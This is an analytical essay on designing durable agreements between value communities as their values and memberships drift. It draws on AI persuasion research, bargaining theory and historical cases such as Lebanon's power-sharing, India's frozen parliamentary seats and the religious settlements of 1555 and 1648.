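Views on British policy may be easier to change than the value that holds a community together. Two smaller experiments studied views closer to that kind of value. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, each participant discussed the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots, one that argued from fixed moral rules and one that argued from overall consequences.

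Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they relied on rules and by 0.98 in how much they relied on consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered particular answers without adopting the principle behind them.

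In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults rate how wrong various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discuss some of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues say their checks rule this out, but the sample is small and the follow-up was short. The political experiments still had a third or more of their effect after one month.

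AI can also shift people's priorities unintentionally. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a study in which 200 American adults gave advice on real dilemmas, most of them after discussing the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything. Those who had a conversation gave personal interests 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more weight relative to social ones than people who only read a fixed AI-written text. The shift had almost disappeared by the next task. It is still worth watching because all three models pushed in the same direction, so their effects won't cancel out across a population as those of rival campaigns might.

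The delegate can't tell from a change of opinion whether anyone will leave A. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared AI's effects on attitudes with its effects on actions such as signing petitions, and found no correlation between them. Effects on actions may also fade. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who had talked to an AI gave Save the Children 21.3 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. When the team offered them another £1 about four and a half months later, it could no longer detect any effect.

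### A horizon of ten to twenty years

Hackenburg and colleagues studied only adults in both sets of experiments. If most people's outlook settles before adulthood, AI could change a community most by talking to its children, and these experiments can't measure that effect. It would appear slowly, as the children replaced older members, and change through this kind of replacement is otherwise the part of the forecast that looks most reliable.

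A survey of today's adults leaves out a steadily growing share of future adults. In a population of constant size where everyone becomes an adult at 21 and dies at 85, 16% of adults ten years after the survey will have been too young to take part. That share rises to 31% after 20 years and about 62% after 40 years, and nearly half of the people in that last group had not been born when the survey was taken.

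For a community with ordinary lifespans, it therefore seems reasonable to forecast which way values will move over about ten years. Twenty years may be possible if the young already hold visibly different views and adults have been changing their minds slowly. These limits are a judgement, and they assume that AI persuasion stays roughly as weak in the long run as the ten-month results suggest. Those results come from people who talked to a persuasive AI a few times at most, so they provide little evidence about people who talk to one every day for decades.

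A forecast for year 40 is better treated as a set of scenarios, including some in which A's members still treasure the empty moon and others in which they would gladly sell it. In the earlier example, the delegate's decision to keep or sell A's claim could depend on whether later members would value it at 2 or at 7, and no current method can predict that forty years ahead.

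## What a firm commitment buys and what flexibility costs

If nobody can predict what A and B will value in year 40, their delegates have to decide in year 0 how hard the deal should be to leave. A promise that B's successors can drop at will is worth little to A, but if they can never drop it, they may be held to terms that have become terrible for them and no longer help anyone in A.

### Putting a price on exit

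Suppose A loses 4 units of value by giving up the veto and gains 6 if B's successors keep the promise to protect the moon. If q is the chance that they keep it, A expects to gain 6q, so it should sign only if q is at least 2/3. At q = 0.5, A should refuse, however much B wants the nearby projects. A firmer commitment would raise q and make the deal possible.

An exit fee could also make the deal worth signing for A. If B's successors may leave by paying A a fee f, A expects 6q + f(1 − q) and should sign if this is at least 4. At q = 0.5, the fee must be at least 2.

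The fee also changes q, because some successors who would leave if it were free will stay if they have to pay. Say there is a 50% chance that they won't want to leave, and that otherwise their gain from leaving is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. They leave only if the gain exceeds the fee f, so q = 0.5 + 0.05f. A then expects 3 + 0.8f − 0.05f², and a fee of about 1.4 is enough.

A fee that is just high enough to get A to sign can still allow wasteful exits. With a fee of 2, B's successors would leave for a gain of 3. They would end up 1 better off, while A would receive 2 instead of 6. With a fee of 6, A gets 6 whether or not B leaves, and B leaves only when it gains more from leaving than the protection is worth to A. In this example that happens 20% of the time, and the option to leave is worth 0.4 to B on average.

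It is hard to know that the right figure is 6. Members who revere the moon may say that no payment could replace it, and by year 40 A may value the protection at 2, or at 20. A also has to collect the fee. If it expects to succeed only half the time, the fee has to rise from 2 to 4, leaving aside any effect on q. B's present members could put the money in escrow at the signing, so that the people who made the promise also put up the fee.

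AI agents differ widely in how well they keep promises. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical language models play a board game in which a player often needed coloured chips that only the other held. Players could promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to. Across six models, players failed to keep 32% of these promises, either because they refused or because they had run out of chips. The rate was 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

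In another version, players first negotiated a contract that software then enforced. A player who couldn't make a promised transfer scored zero, which worked like a very large exit fee. Average joint reward rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's reward rose by 68%, and the stronger player's did not change significantly.

Contracts in ordinary language did worse than coded ones. When both players needed each other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with an ordinary-language contract that another model had to interpret on every turn. Wyse and colleagues warn that precise contracts may do less well where the parties can't foresee every outcome. They did not test renegotiation, and all six models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

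### A floor with freedom above it

A community may want to limit what its future members can do while leaving them room to respond to events. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) works out the best limit for someone who expects to be tempted to overspend.

In the model, a person divides fixed resources between spending now, c, and saving, k. The earlier self judges outcomes by θU(c) + W(k), where θ is how urgent the spending turns out to be. The later self knows θ and makes the actual choice, but maximizes θU(c) + βW(k). Since β is below 1, the later self gives savings less weight than the earlier self would like. No outsider can verify θ, so a contract can't specify the right spending for every case, and the earlier self can only remove some of the later self's options.

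The best rule always includes a minimum level of saving. A later self who faces urgency θ chooses as the earlier self would if the urgency were θ/β. If θ/β is higher than urgency can ever be, the earlier self would never approve that choice, so ruling it out loses nothing. The best minimum is somewhat higher than this requires, so it also rules out a few choices that the earlier self might have approved.

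The best rule is a floor alone if and only if (1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ) rises with θ over the range where the floor doesn't bind. θ is the level of urgency, f(θ) is its probability density, and F(θ) is the probability that urgency is no higher than θ. Roughly, the condition requires that the density not fall too steeply as urgency rises. Where it does, the earlier self can do better by also removing some options above the floor.

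Suppose A's founders hold a claim to 60% of the moon and will let later members sell some of it to meet needs at home. The founders value both uses logarithmically, think θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and expect later members to give the moon 0.8 times the weight the founders give it. The best rule then requires later members to keep at least 26.7% of the moon and lets them decide how much of the rest to sell.

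| Urgency of needs at home | Share founders would keep | Share later members would keep if free | Share kept under the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 20.9% | 26.7% |

If the founders expected later members to give the moon half as much weight, the best floor would be 30%. No later member would then want to keep more than the minimum, so the freedom to do so would be worthless. This rule leaves later members less room the more disagreement the founders expect.

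But members whose values have drifted aren't yielding to temptation, as Ulysses would have been. Amador and colleagues point out that their result needs only a disagreement, whatever its source. They apply it to parents who want a child to study more and to citizens who want to cap their government's spending. The floor is therefore still the founders' best rule when values drift, but only because the calculation scores every outcome by the founders' preferences. If it used the later members' preferences, the best rule would be no floor. Founders who have a right to bind their successors can use the model to choose a rule, but they can't use it to determine whether they have that right.

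The founders also need to know which way their successors' views will shift. If later members might revere the moon even more than the founders do, the case for a one-sided floor weakens. The model excludes payments, so it can't be used to compare a floor with an exit fee. A and B could use both. For example, B might promise never to settle 40% of the moon, and let its successors settle another 20% for a fee.

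### Giving weight to whoever predicted better

A and B could also have a single agent carry out the deal for both. A natural design would have it maximize a weighted sum of the two communities' utilities, with weights fixed when the deal is signed. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this design misses possible gains when the two sides have different beliefs.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Splitting it gives each 20. No fixed weights can make the robot follow the policy they both prefer.

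A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one side without being worse for the other, with each side judging by its own beliefs. If the robot can also choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂, where E₁ is an expectation by Alice's beliefs and E₂ is one by Bob's. Each expectation is a sum over the things the robot might observe. Grouping the terms for one observation, o, gives

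w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o],

where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to o in advance. The robot can choose a different action after each observation, so it should maximize this expression for whichever o it sees. Alice's weight is now w₁P₁(o) and Bob's is w₂P₂(o).

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes their weights to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. Each new observation multiplies a side's weight by the probability that side gave it, so a side that keeps predicting better can end up with nearly all the weight.

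This doesn't tell an agent what to do when values change, because U₁ and U₂ stay fixed. Alice still likes cake after she loses the bet. If A and B start with the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the weights never change. In year 40 the agent would still serve the values A gave it in year 0, even if nobody in A held them any more.

A and B could in effect bet on drift. Suppose A's founders put the chance that A loses half its members by year 40 at 10%, and B's founders put it at 60%. If A does lose half its members, B's weight rises sixfold relative to A's. The agent then gives more weight to what B's founders wanted, and A's 300 remaining members gain no say. A loses influence because its founders were too optimistic, at a time when it has fewer people to defend it. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if both sides still honour them once the bets are settled, and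 A would have an obvious reason not to.

The result extends to more than two principals, so the agent could treat A's later members as a third party with their own utility function. Somebody would still have to choose those members' starting weight, a problem that Pettigrew's averaging rule also leaves unsolved.

### Fear of the next change

A deal that is easy to amend may still not change when it should. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) explains why a group might refuse a reform that would benefit everyone. In one example, an elite rules an absolute monarchy. Under a constitutional monarchy, the middle class would feel safer and invest more, making both groups better off. But the middle class would then have the power to introduce democracy, which is the worst outcome for the elite.

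Let the elite's payoff in each period be 5 under absolute monarchy, 8 under constitutional monarchy and 2 under democracy. A discount factor δ between 0 and 1 measures how much the next period matters relative to this one. Keeping absolute monarchy is worth 5/(1 − δ) to the elite. Reform to constitutional monarchy is worth 8 + 2δ/(1 − δ), because democracy follows one period later. Reform is better only if δ is below 0.5, so a patient elite refuses it.

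The obstacle is that the middle class can't commit to stopping halfway. A could face the same problem if B offered to pay for a small research station on the protected part of the moon. Both sides might like the idea, but if the station's residents could vote on later amendments, A might refuse because it expects them to vote for a town. If B could bind itself to go no further than the station, perhaps through a high voting threshold for amendments, A could safely agree. A firm commitment on one point would make the rest of the deal more flexible.

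People in this model live forever, and the more patient they are, the more arrangements are stable. This suggests very long-lived communities might be especially reluctant to make small concessions, though real groups are rarely so sure what the next step will be.

Acemoglu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to clubs whose current members vote on who will belong next. A's members might turn away sympathetic newcomers because they expect those newcomers to admit others later who care less about the moon. If a simple membership vote could end the deal, A would have even more reason to keep people out.

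### Hard bargaining over long deals

The prospect of a lasting deal can make it harder to agree on one. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states nearly always have to solve two problems. They first have to choose among several deals that each side would prefer to no deal, and then stop each other from cheating. Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon agrees that a long relationship helps with enforcement but argues that it also encourages both sides to hold out for better terms.

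For example, A could accept terms worth 10 a year now, or go without a deal for a year, hoping to get 12 a year afterwards. If the arrangement ends in five years, accepting is worth 50 and holding out successfully is worth 48. If it ends in fifty years, accepting is worth 500 and holding out successfully is worth 588. B can make the same calculation, and neither knows the worst terms the other would accept, so both may bluff for years. Fearon suggests that this may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than the older theory does.

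AI enforcement would probably strengthen this effect. If B's promise will reliably hold for centuries, A has less reason to worry about cheating and more reason to bargain hard over every percentage point. Long negotiations would be especially damaging to the insurance-like deals that Forethought favours, since waiting reduces what the two sides can gain from them.

### Treaties with an end date

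States often limit the stakes by giving a treaty a fixed term. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, uses a random sample of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004 in the United Nations Treaty Series, more than half of which have a fixed term. According to her book *The Continent of International Law*, the proportion is just over half for environmental agreements and over 80% for economic ones. About 70% of the agreements let a party withdraw, and 19% have an escape clause, which typically excuses a party from some obligation temporarily in special circumstances.

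Koremenos argues that a fixed term can make a promise more credible, because states are more likely to keep an agreement they can soon revise. She classifies 60% of the agreements in her sample as involving high uncertainty about how their gains will change or how they will work in practice, and fixed terms are more common among these. In her earlier article *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, she also links fixed terms to states' aversion to risk and finds them less common where they are burdensome to use.

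The 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas to support the price of coffee, raised a dispute similar to the one over the moon. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African states expected to grow and wanted quotas that could rise with them. Koremenos thinks the coffee dispute would have been intractable without a time limit on the agreement. States kept cooperating after individual agreements ended, and they changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

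She also warns that a long promise is not necessarily a deep one. The United States has ratified human rights treaties that have no end date but are too vague to require much change in its behaviour. Similarly, B might readily promise to "respect" the moon forever if nobody had defined "respect".

These data show what states choose, not whether fixed terms work better. Koremenos also mostly measures uncertainty about markets, technology and politics, not about whether the parties will still want the same things. Coffee quotas are easy to revise, unlike the settlement of a moon. The environmental agreements are a closer comparison, and nearly half of them have no end date.

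### Renegotiating in stages

A review date gives later members a chance to reconsider without ending the deal. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. Forethought attributes this partly to the signatories' uncertainty about how valuable Antarctic resources would be to them, and suggests that the clause may have made the treaty possible.

Forethought sees two dangers in a deal that expires. First, if one party has become much stronger by then, it can demand terms that reflect its strength, and the weaker party loses the insurance that an early deal was meant to provide. By year 40, B's 700 members would be able to dictate terms to A's 300. Second, parties that see the date coming may race for a stronger bargaining position, which could wreck the deal before it expires.

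The race could use up half the value of what the two sides are fighting over, as a simple contest shows. Suppose each percentage point of the moon is worth 1 to each side and, when the deal expires, they divide the protected 60% in proportion to what each has spent on gaining power. If both spend 15, neither can gain by spending more or less. Each then gets 30 points, for a net 15, whereas each would have kept all 30 if neither had spent anything.

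If 40% of the moon is permanently protected and only the other 20% is open to review, each side spends 5 instead of 15 on the race because there is less to win. The permanent protection also limits how much A can lose if it is weak when the review comes.

Much also depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the protection lapses, B can wait for the date. If the old terms continue, A can refuse every proposal, and the review may change nothing. A fee agreed in year 0 would avoid both problems. B could settle some of the open 20% without A's permission, but it would have to pay a fee it had accepted before it knew how strong it would become.

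A could also give up its veto in stages, one area of nearby land at a time. If A loses 1 for each of four areas, rather than 4 for the whole veto at once, it risks less before it learns whether B keeps its word, and it still has something to withhold at each review. But this works only if the stages continue until B can reach the moon. Before then, B gives up nothing by holding back, so A learns very little from B's restraint.

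## Fixed shares or shares that follow membership

With a review date, later members must argue over new terms when they already know which community has become stronger. A and B could avoid some of that argument by writing a formula into the deal that adjusts A's share of the moon as the communities grow and shrink.

A *fixed share* is a division set at signing that doesn't follow later changes in membership. A *membership-indexed share* is a division recalculated as the communities' numbers change. The two can also be blended:

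A's share = λ × A's original share + (1 − λ) × A's current fraction of members,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the communities choose when they sign. In year 40, A has 300 of the 1,000 members. A fixed share (λ = 1) gives it 60% of the moon and an indexed share (λ = 0) gives it 30%. With λ = 0.5, it gets 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45%.

A fixed share keeps the protected area constant. An indexed share changes with membership so that each member's portion stays at 0.1 percentage points of the moon. If the share is fixed, each member's portion in year 40 is 0.2 points in A and about 0.06 in B.

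Whether B can fairly complain about that depends on why the delegates chose 60%. A had 60% of the members at the signing and got 60% of the moon. If the delegates based the share on membership, B can argue that the reason for it no longer holds. If A got the share in return for not using its veto, the match is a coincidence, and a fall in A's membership wouldn't usually be a reason to change it. The delegates should record which reason applied.

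### What each rule rewards

When one member moves from B to A, A's fraction of the 1,000 members rises by 0.1 percentage points, so its share under the blend rises by 0.05 points. On a moon the size of Earth's, that is about 19,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Wales.

In year 40, a newcomer from outside both communities would raise A's fraction by about 0.07 points, less than a convert from B would, because the total grows too. The other 0.03 points that a convert brings come from B's loss of a member, so A gains a little whenever somebody leaves B, even if they join neither community. Indexing therefore rewards recruitment, high birth rates, keeping lapsed members on the rolls and making life in the other community unpleasant. A larger λ weakens all these incentives in proportion, while a ban on seeking converts would address only the incentive to recruit.

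With a fixed share, A keeps 60% of the moon whether it has 600 members or three. It doesn't need to recruit, and as members leave, each remaining member has a say over more of the moon. If the share were land to live on, members would have a reason to keep newcomers out, as in the clubs that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. This matters less for an empty moon, because one person's enjoyment of it doesn't reduce anyone else's.

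Indexing has another drawback when the thing being divided can't be restored. Suppose A's fraction is 60% at one count, 50% at the next and 60% at the one after. B may settle a tenth of the moon after the second count, and nobody can make that land untouched again when A's fraction recovers. If B always builds as soon as it's allowed to, the protected area will shrink to the lowest share the formula has ever produced, even if A's numbers only fluctuate.

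### Lebanon's uncounted population

Lebanon has divided political power between religious communities in fixed shares for most of its history. A census in 1932, when France governed the country, found six Christians for every five Muslims. *Religious Groups In Lebanon* (2009) explains that this ratio became the basis for assigning political and administrative posts. Seats in parliament were divided in the same ratio, according to the reference work Country Studies, and the system continued after independence in 1943.

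Lebanon has not held a census since. Country Studies says that governments avoided one because Christians, mainly Maronites, feared that a Muslim majority would end their privileges. The civil registry is a poor substitute because it usually records people in their place of origin rather than where they live, as *The Population of Lebanon* points out.

The ratio has changed once, when the Taif Agreement of 1989, which helped to end a long civil war, divided the seats equally between Christians and Muslims. The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement* stresses that this shift came only after the war, and that it took another political crisis, in 2008, for Shia constituencies to gain more power.

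Equal division still seems far from the actual population shares. Annahar's *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (2019) covers a private estimate that Christians make up 30.6% of Lebanese nationals. The original ratio gave them six-elevenths of the seats, or 54.5%. By that estimate, Taif's cut to 50% moved them less than a fifth of the way to an indexed share, roughly what the blend would give with λ = 0.81.

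The original count was open to dispute. The Monthly's *The Lebanese and Their Sects* reports that 1,046,146 people were registered as Lebanese in 1932, but only 793,396 of them lived in the country. Most of the emigrants were Christian, and *Demography and Politics in Lebanon under the Mandate* treats them as key to how the ratios came about. Rania Maktabi, a scholar quoted in The Nation, argues that Muslims have been the majority since modern Lebanon was created and that numbers never justified Christian dominance.

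A fixed share preserves any mistake or cheating in the founding count. If A's 600 members in year 0 included 100 who had long since lost interest, a fixed 60% would reward A for them permanently. An indexed share, however, gives people a new opportunity to cheat at every count.

Lebanon's case suggests that a share is fragile if people justify it by a headcount and then refuse to count again. It doesn't prove that fixed shares cause wars, because the system was under pressure from outside the country as well as within it, and an honest census in 1950 might have started the fighting earlier. A could more easily defend its 60% as what it got in exchange for the veto, because a new census couldn't refute that justification.

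### India's frozen seats

India began with an indexed rule and later suspended it. Its constitution allocates seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, to states in proportion to population and requires that they be readjusted after every census. India readjusted them after the censuses of 1951, 1961 and 1971. In 1976 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government froze the allocation for 25 years because it worried that the rule would penalize states whose birth rates had fallen. A later amendment extended the freeze until the first census after 2026. The United States still reallocates its House seats among the states by population every ten years.

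Tillin, Vaishnav and Robaina (2026) estimate in *Delimitation After Defeat* that since 1971 the population has grown by about 215% in Bihar, in the north, and 70% in Kerala, in the south. According to The Indian Express' *Delimitation, women's reservation, balancing North-South divide* (2026), southern parties say their states shouldn't be punished for successful population control.

The freeze is a rough test of whether indexing seats to population makes people have more children. Bihar's population more than tripled while growth brought it no extra seats, so something else must have driven that growth. The southern complaint is therefore stronger as a point about fairness than about incentives. Value communities may respond more to the incentive, since they can recruit adults much faster than a state can raise its birth rate.

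Political scientists measure the gap between seats and population with the Samuels-Snyder index. It takes the difference between each state's share of seats, sᵢ, and its share of population, pᵢ, ignores the sign, and halves the total:

D = ½ × Σ |sᵢ − pᵢ|.

Halving avoids counting each misplaced seat twice. Tillin and colleagues put D at about 8% for the Lok Sabha, or around 44 of its 543 seats. For the moon, a fixed share in year 40 gives D = ½ × (30 + 30) = 30%, nearly four times the Lok Sabha figure. The blend reduces this to 30λ%, or 15% with λ = 0.5.

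Freezing the shares has also made it harder to unfreeze them. With the total kept at 543, making the shares proportional to population again would have moved 19 seats between states on the 2001 census figures. It would move about 26 on the 2011 figures and 36 on projections for 2026.

| State | Seats now | Seats if indexed to 2026 projections | Seats with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil Nadu | 39 | 29 | 34 |
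| Kerala | 20 | 14 | 17 |
| Bihar | 40 | 49 | 44.5 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 91 | 85.5 |

The government tried to change the system in April 2026. Ministers promised that every state would keep its share, but the text of their bill contained no such guarantee. PRS Legislative Research's *The Constitution (One Hundred and Thirty-First Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would have removed the freeze and returned to allocation by population. The bill won a majority in the Lok Sabha, 298 to 230, but fell short of the two-thirds it needed.

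A revised package passed the Lok Sabha by 363 votes to 166 and the upper house by 177 to 65 on 3 December. Mint's *Rajya Sabha passes Delimitation Bill with 177 votes in favour* (2026) reports that each state would get 50% more seats, but seats would still be divided between states using 1971 figures until 2051. The DMK, a party from Tamil Nadu, supported the package after getting written commitments that the state would keep its 7.18% share of seats. The change is not yet law, and at least 14 of the 28 state legislatures must ratify it before the president can assent, according to DNA's *Delimitation and women's reservation bills head to Rajya Sabha* (2026).

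If they do, a freeze that was meant to last 25 years will last 75, and by then the seats will reflect an 80-year-old census. Governments have found it easier to extend the freeze than to persuade the states that benefit from it to accept a loss. A and B should therefore expect the rule they adopt in year 0 to be hard to replace, even if they call it temporary. India could also ease the dispute by enlarging its parliament so that every state gained seats, but A and B don't have a similar option because the moon's size is fixed.

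Tillin and colleagues describe the frozen seats as half of an informal bargain. The richer southern states have more seats than their populations warrant, and they help to finance transfers to the poorer northern states. Indexing the seats to population without changing the transfers would upset that balance. A could make the same objection if B proposed in year 40 to index shares of the moon to membership, because B would keep everything it had built nearby and A would not get its veto back. If the delegates want an indexed share, they need to agree on it in year 0, when A can ask for something in return for the extra risk.

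### Groups named in advance and groups that voters define

Both rules depend on A and B continuing to exist as groups. Lebanon's system names the groups that share power, and someone who identifies as neither Christian nor Muslim has no place in its ratio. The political scientists John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary call this kind of system corporate power-sharing. They contrast it with liberal power-sharing, in which groups earn their share by winning votes, under whatever identity voters choose to support. Arend Lijphart, another political scientist, draws the same contrast between predetermined and self-determined groups.

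Suppose that by year 40, the 1,000 members include 200 who want a single research station on an otherwise empty moon. If the deal recognizes only A and B, each of those 200 has to count as a member of one or the other. With self-determined groups, they could register as a third community and claim a one-fifth share. Predetermined groups can have fixed or indexed shares, but self-determined groups' shares have to follow membership, because the latest vote sets them.

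That flexibility would take away the guarantee A made concessions to get. The 200 people in the middle gave up nothing in year 0, and if A's share depended on the latest vote, B's promise would protect A only to the extent that A stayed popular.

People disagree about which kind works better, and both sides cite Iraq. *Iraq's Constitution of 2005*, which argues against "consociationalism 'light'", partly blames the country's turmoil on power-sharing that was temporary and liberal, and on the lack of a durable national arrangement. World Politics Review's *Identity Politics* says Iraq has elements of the communal model, in which the rules name ethnic groups, and that the results have been highly problematic. Iraq has had so many other troubles that its experience can't settle the question.

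A and B may be able to use both kinds of share. The promise that 60% of the moon will stay untouched doesn't need to name a group, since it describes the moon. Only the right to waive the protection has to belong to somebody. The delegates could fix the protected area and let everyone who holds the founding value at the time, in A or outside it, vote on whether to release B from the promise. They would have to guard against people from B falsely claiming to hold that value.

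### Members who can be copied

Headcounts would mean much less if some members were digital minds (minds that run as software). In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that such minds could be copied rapidly, so their numbers could grow far faster than any human population. A community could then create new members before each count.

If the share were fully indexed in year 40, 750 copies would bring A's 300 members to 1,050 and its share back to 60%. Ten thousand copies would take it to almost 94%. B could respond by copying its own members. If both communities multiplied their numbers by a hundred, their shares would not change, but both would have spent a great deal on computing.

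The blend limits the damage because A's fraction of members can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. With λ = 0.5, A's share stays between 30% and 80%. That range is still wide, and whoever owns more computers could move the share within it, which a fixed share would prevent.

The communities could treat all copies of one mind as a single member. This would work well for copies made the night before a count, but copies that have lived separately for thirty years may disagree about the moon, and giving them one vote between them then seems unfair. Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. Giving each copy an equal claim to the moon would be naive in this sense, though the copies may be owed other things.

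The deal could instead limit how quickly each roll may grow in the formula. If the count could rise by at most 2% a year, A's 300 could become no more than 366 in ten years, however many copies it made. The limit would also hold back a community that was growing honestly, but its count would catch up eventually.

### Floors, averages and limits on change

With two communities, a floor under one's share is also a *cap*, or maximum, on the other's, so a 40% floor for A limits B to 60%. The communities could base shares on a *moving average*, the mean of the last few counts, so that one unusual count matters less. They could also limit how much the share can change after each count.

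To compare these, suppose the communities count their members every ten years, and A's fraction falls from 60% at signing to 55%, 45%, 35% and then 30% in year 40. The middle column of results shows what happens if it stays at 30% after that. The last column shows a separate test, where A has 60% of the real members at three counts in a row, but B adds 2,000 false members before the third, so A appears to have only 20%.

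| Rule | A's share in year 40 | A's share in year 60 | After one false count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fully indexed | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Blend, λ = 0.5 | 45% | 45% | 40% |
| Indexed, with a 40% floor | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average of the last three counts | 37% | 30% | 47% |
| Indexed, moving at most 5 points per count | 40% | 30% | 55% |

The moving average and the limit on change protect A fairly well from a single false count, but they only delay the effect of a lasting decline. By year 60 both give the same 30% as full indexing. The delay still gives A twenty years' warning in which to recover or buy extra protection from B. A floor, by contrast, protects A permanently, but above 40% a false count takes full effect.

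A floor and an average therefore work better together. With a 40% floor and a three-count average, the false count would leave A at 47%, and the long decline would leave it at 40% in years 40 and 60. Even the 13-point loss from the false count could be permanent if B settled the land before anyone found the fraud, so B should have to wait to settle it until independent auditors have checked the rolls.

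The level of the floor matters more than the details of the average, because the floor is the only share of the moon that A can be sure of. A floor also brings back, in a smaller form, the complaint that indexing was meant to address. If A dwindled to 30 members and B grew to 7,000, a 40% floor would seem almost as unreasonable to B's members as the original 60%.

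## Settlements that fixed religious allegiance and pacts against conversion

The formulas for dividing the moon take changes in membership as given. A and B could instead decide in advance which rights a change of allegiance would not affect, or agree not to recruit each other's members. Catholics and Protestants tried both in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of hundreds of territories that covered most of German-speaking Europe. Their settlements of 1555 and 1648 left an unusually long record of what happens when people fix the allegiance of later generations.

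### Augsburg and the ruler's choice

The Empire's Catholics and Lutherans fought two wars before making peace at Augsburg in 1555. The settlement let each secular ruler choose one of the two confessions (rival churches, each with its own statement of belief) for his whole territory. In 1586 Joachim Stephan, a law professor, summed up the rule as *cuius regio, eius religio*, which the encyclopedia article *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)* translates as "whose the regime, his the religion".

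*The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, translated in German History in Documents and Images, allowed subjects who rejected their ruler's choice of religion to sell their property and leave with their families, once they had paid any taxes they owed and a fee for release from servile duties. Most subjects were serfs who couldn't afford the fee, as Spenkuch points out in *The Protestant Ethic and Work* (2011), so few could use the right to leave.

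The peace covered only Catholics and Lutherans. Calvinists, another branch of Protestantism, had no protection, but a fair number of territories adopted Calvinism anyway. The treaty's list of groups was soon out of date, and the text had no provision for adding another.

The most dangerous gap concerned bishops and abbots who also ruled territories. Under a clause called the ecclesiastical reservation, a prelate who left the Catholic Church immediately lost his office, lands and income, and Catholics chose his successor. The text records that the two sides could not agree on this point. King Ferdinand used the emperor's authority to impose the clause, so Protestants could say they had never accepted it.

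Archbishop Gebhard Truchsess von Waldburg of Cologne tested the clause in 1582, when he became a Protestant to marry a Protestant canoness and tried to keep his office. The archbishop was one of the seven electors who chose the emperor. *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation* (Cantoni, 2013) lists the others as the prince-bishops of Mainz and Trier, the king of Bohemia, and the rulers of Brandenburg, Saxony and the Palatinate. The last three were Protestant, so if Cologne had joined them, a Catholic majority of four to three would have become a Protestant one. Gebhard lost the war that followed, and a Catholic replaced him.

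A and B could create the same danger if they gave one officer of A the power to release B from its promise. B would then have little reason to persuade A's other members and could concentrate on that officer. If the officer sincerely changed their mind or took a bribe, the whole moon could be opened to settlement.

Disputes over church property also continued. The peace lasted about sixty years, until the Thirty Years' War began in 1618. In 1629, Emperor Ferdinand II ordered Protestants to return the church lands they had taken since 1552, including some that families had held for two generations. The negotiators who ended the war in 1648 wrote in their treaty that religious grievances had been its main cause, though by then Sweden and France were also fighting for power and territory.

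### The reference year 1624

The Treaty of Osnabrück, one of the two treaties in the Peace of Westphalia, contained the main religious terms. It confirmed the Augsburg settlement, extended it to Calvinists and set 1 January 1624 as a reference date. Whoever had held church lands on that date would keep them, according to the text in German History in Documents and Images. Lutherans under Catholic rulers could continue any form of worship they had practised during that year. Where Catholics and Lutherans shared a monastery or hospital, they were to keep the same proportions as in 1624.

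The date was a compromise. Protestants wanted 1618, before the emperor's early victories, while a treaty of 1635 had used 1627, when Catholics held much more. Any such date preserves the gains that one side had made by then. For example, if A was already losing members before year 0, it would prefer a count from year −5, while B would want the latest possible count.

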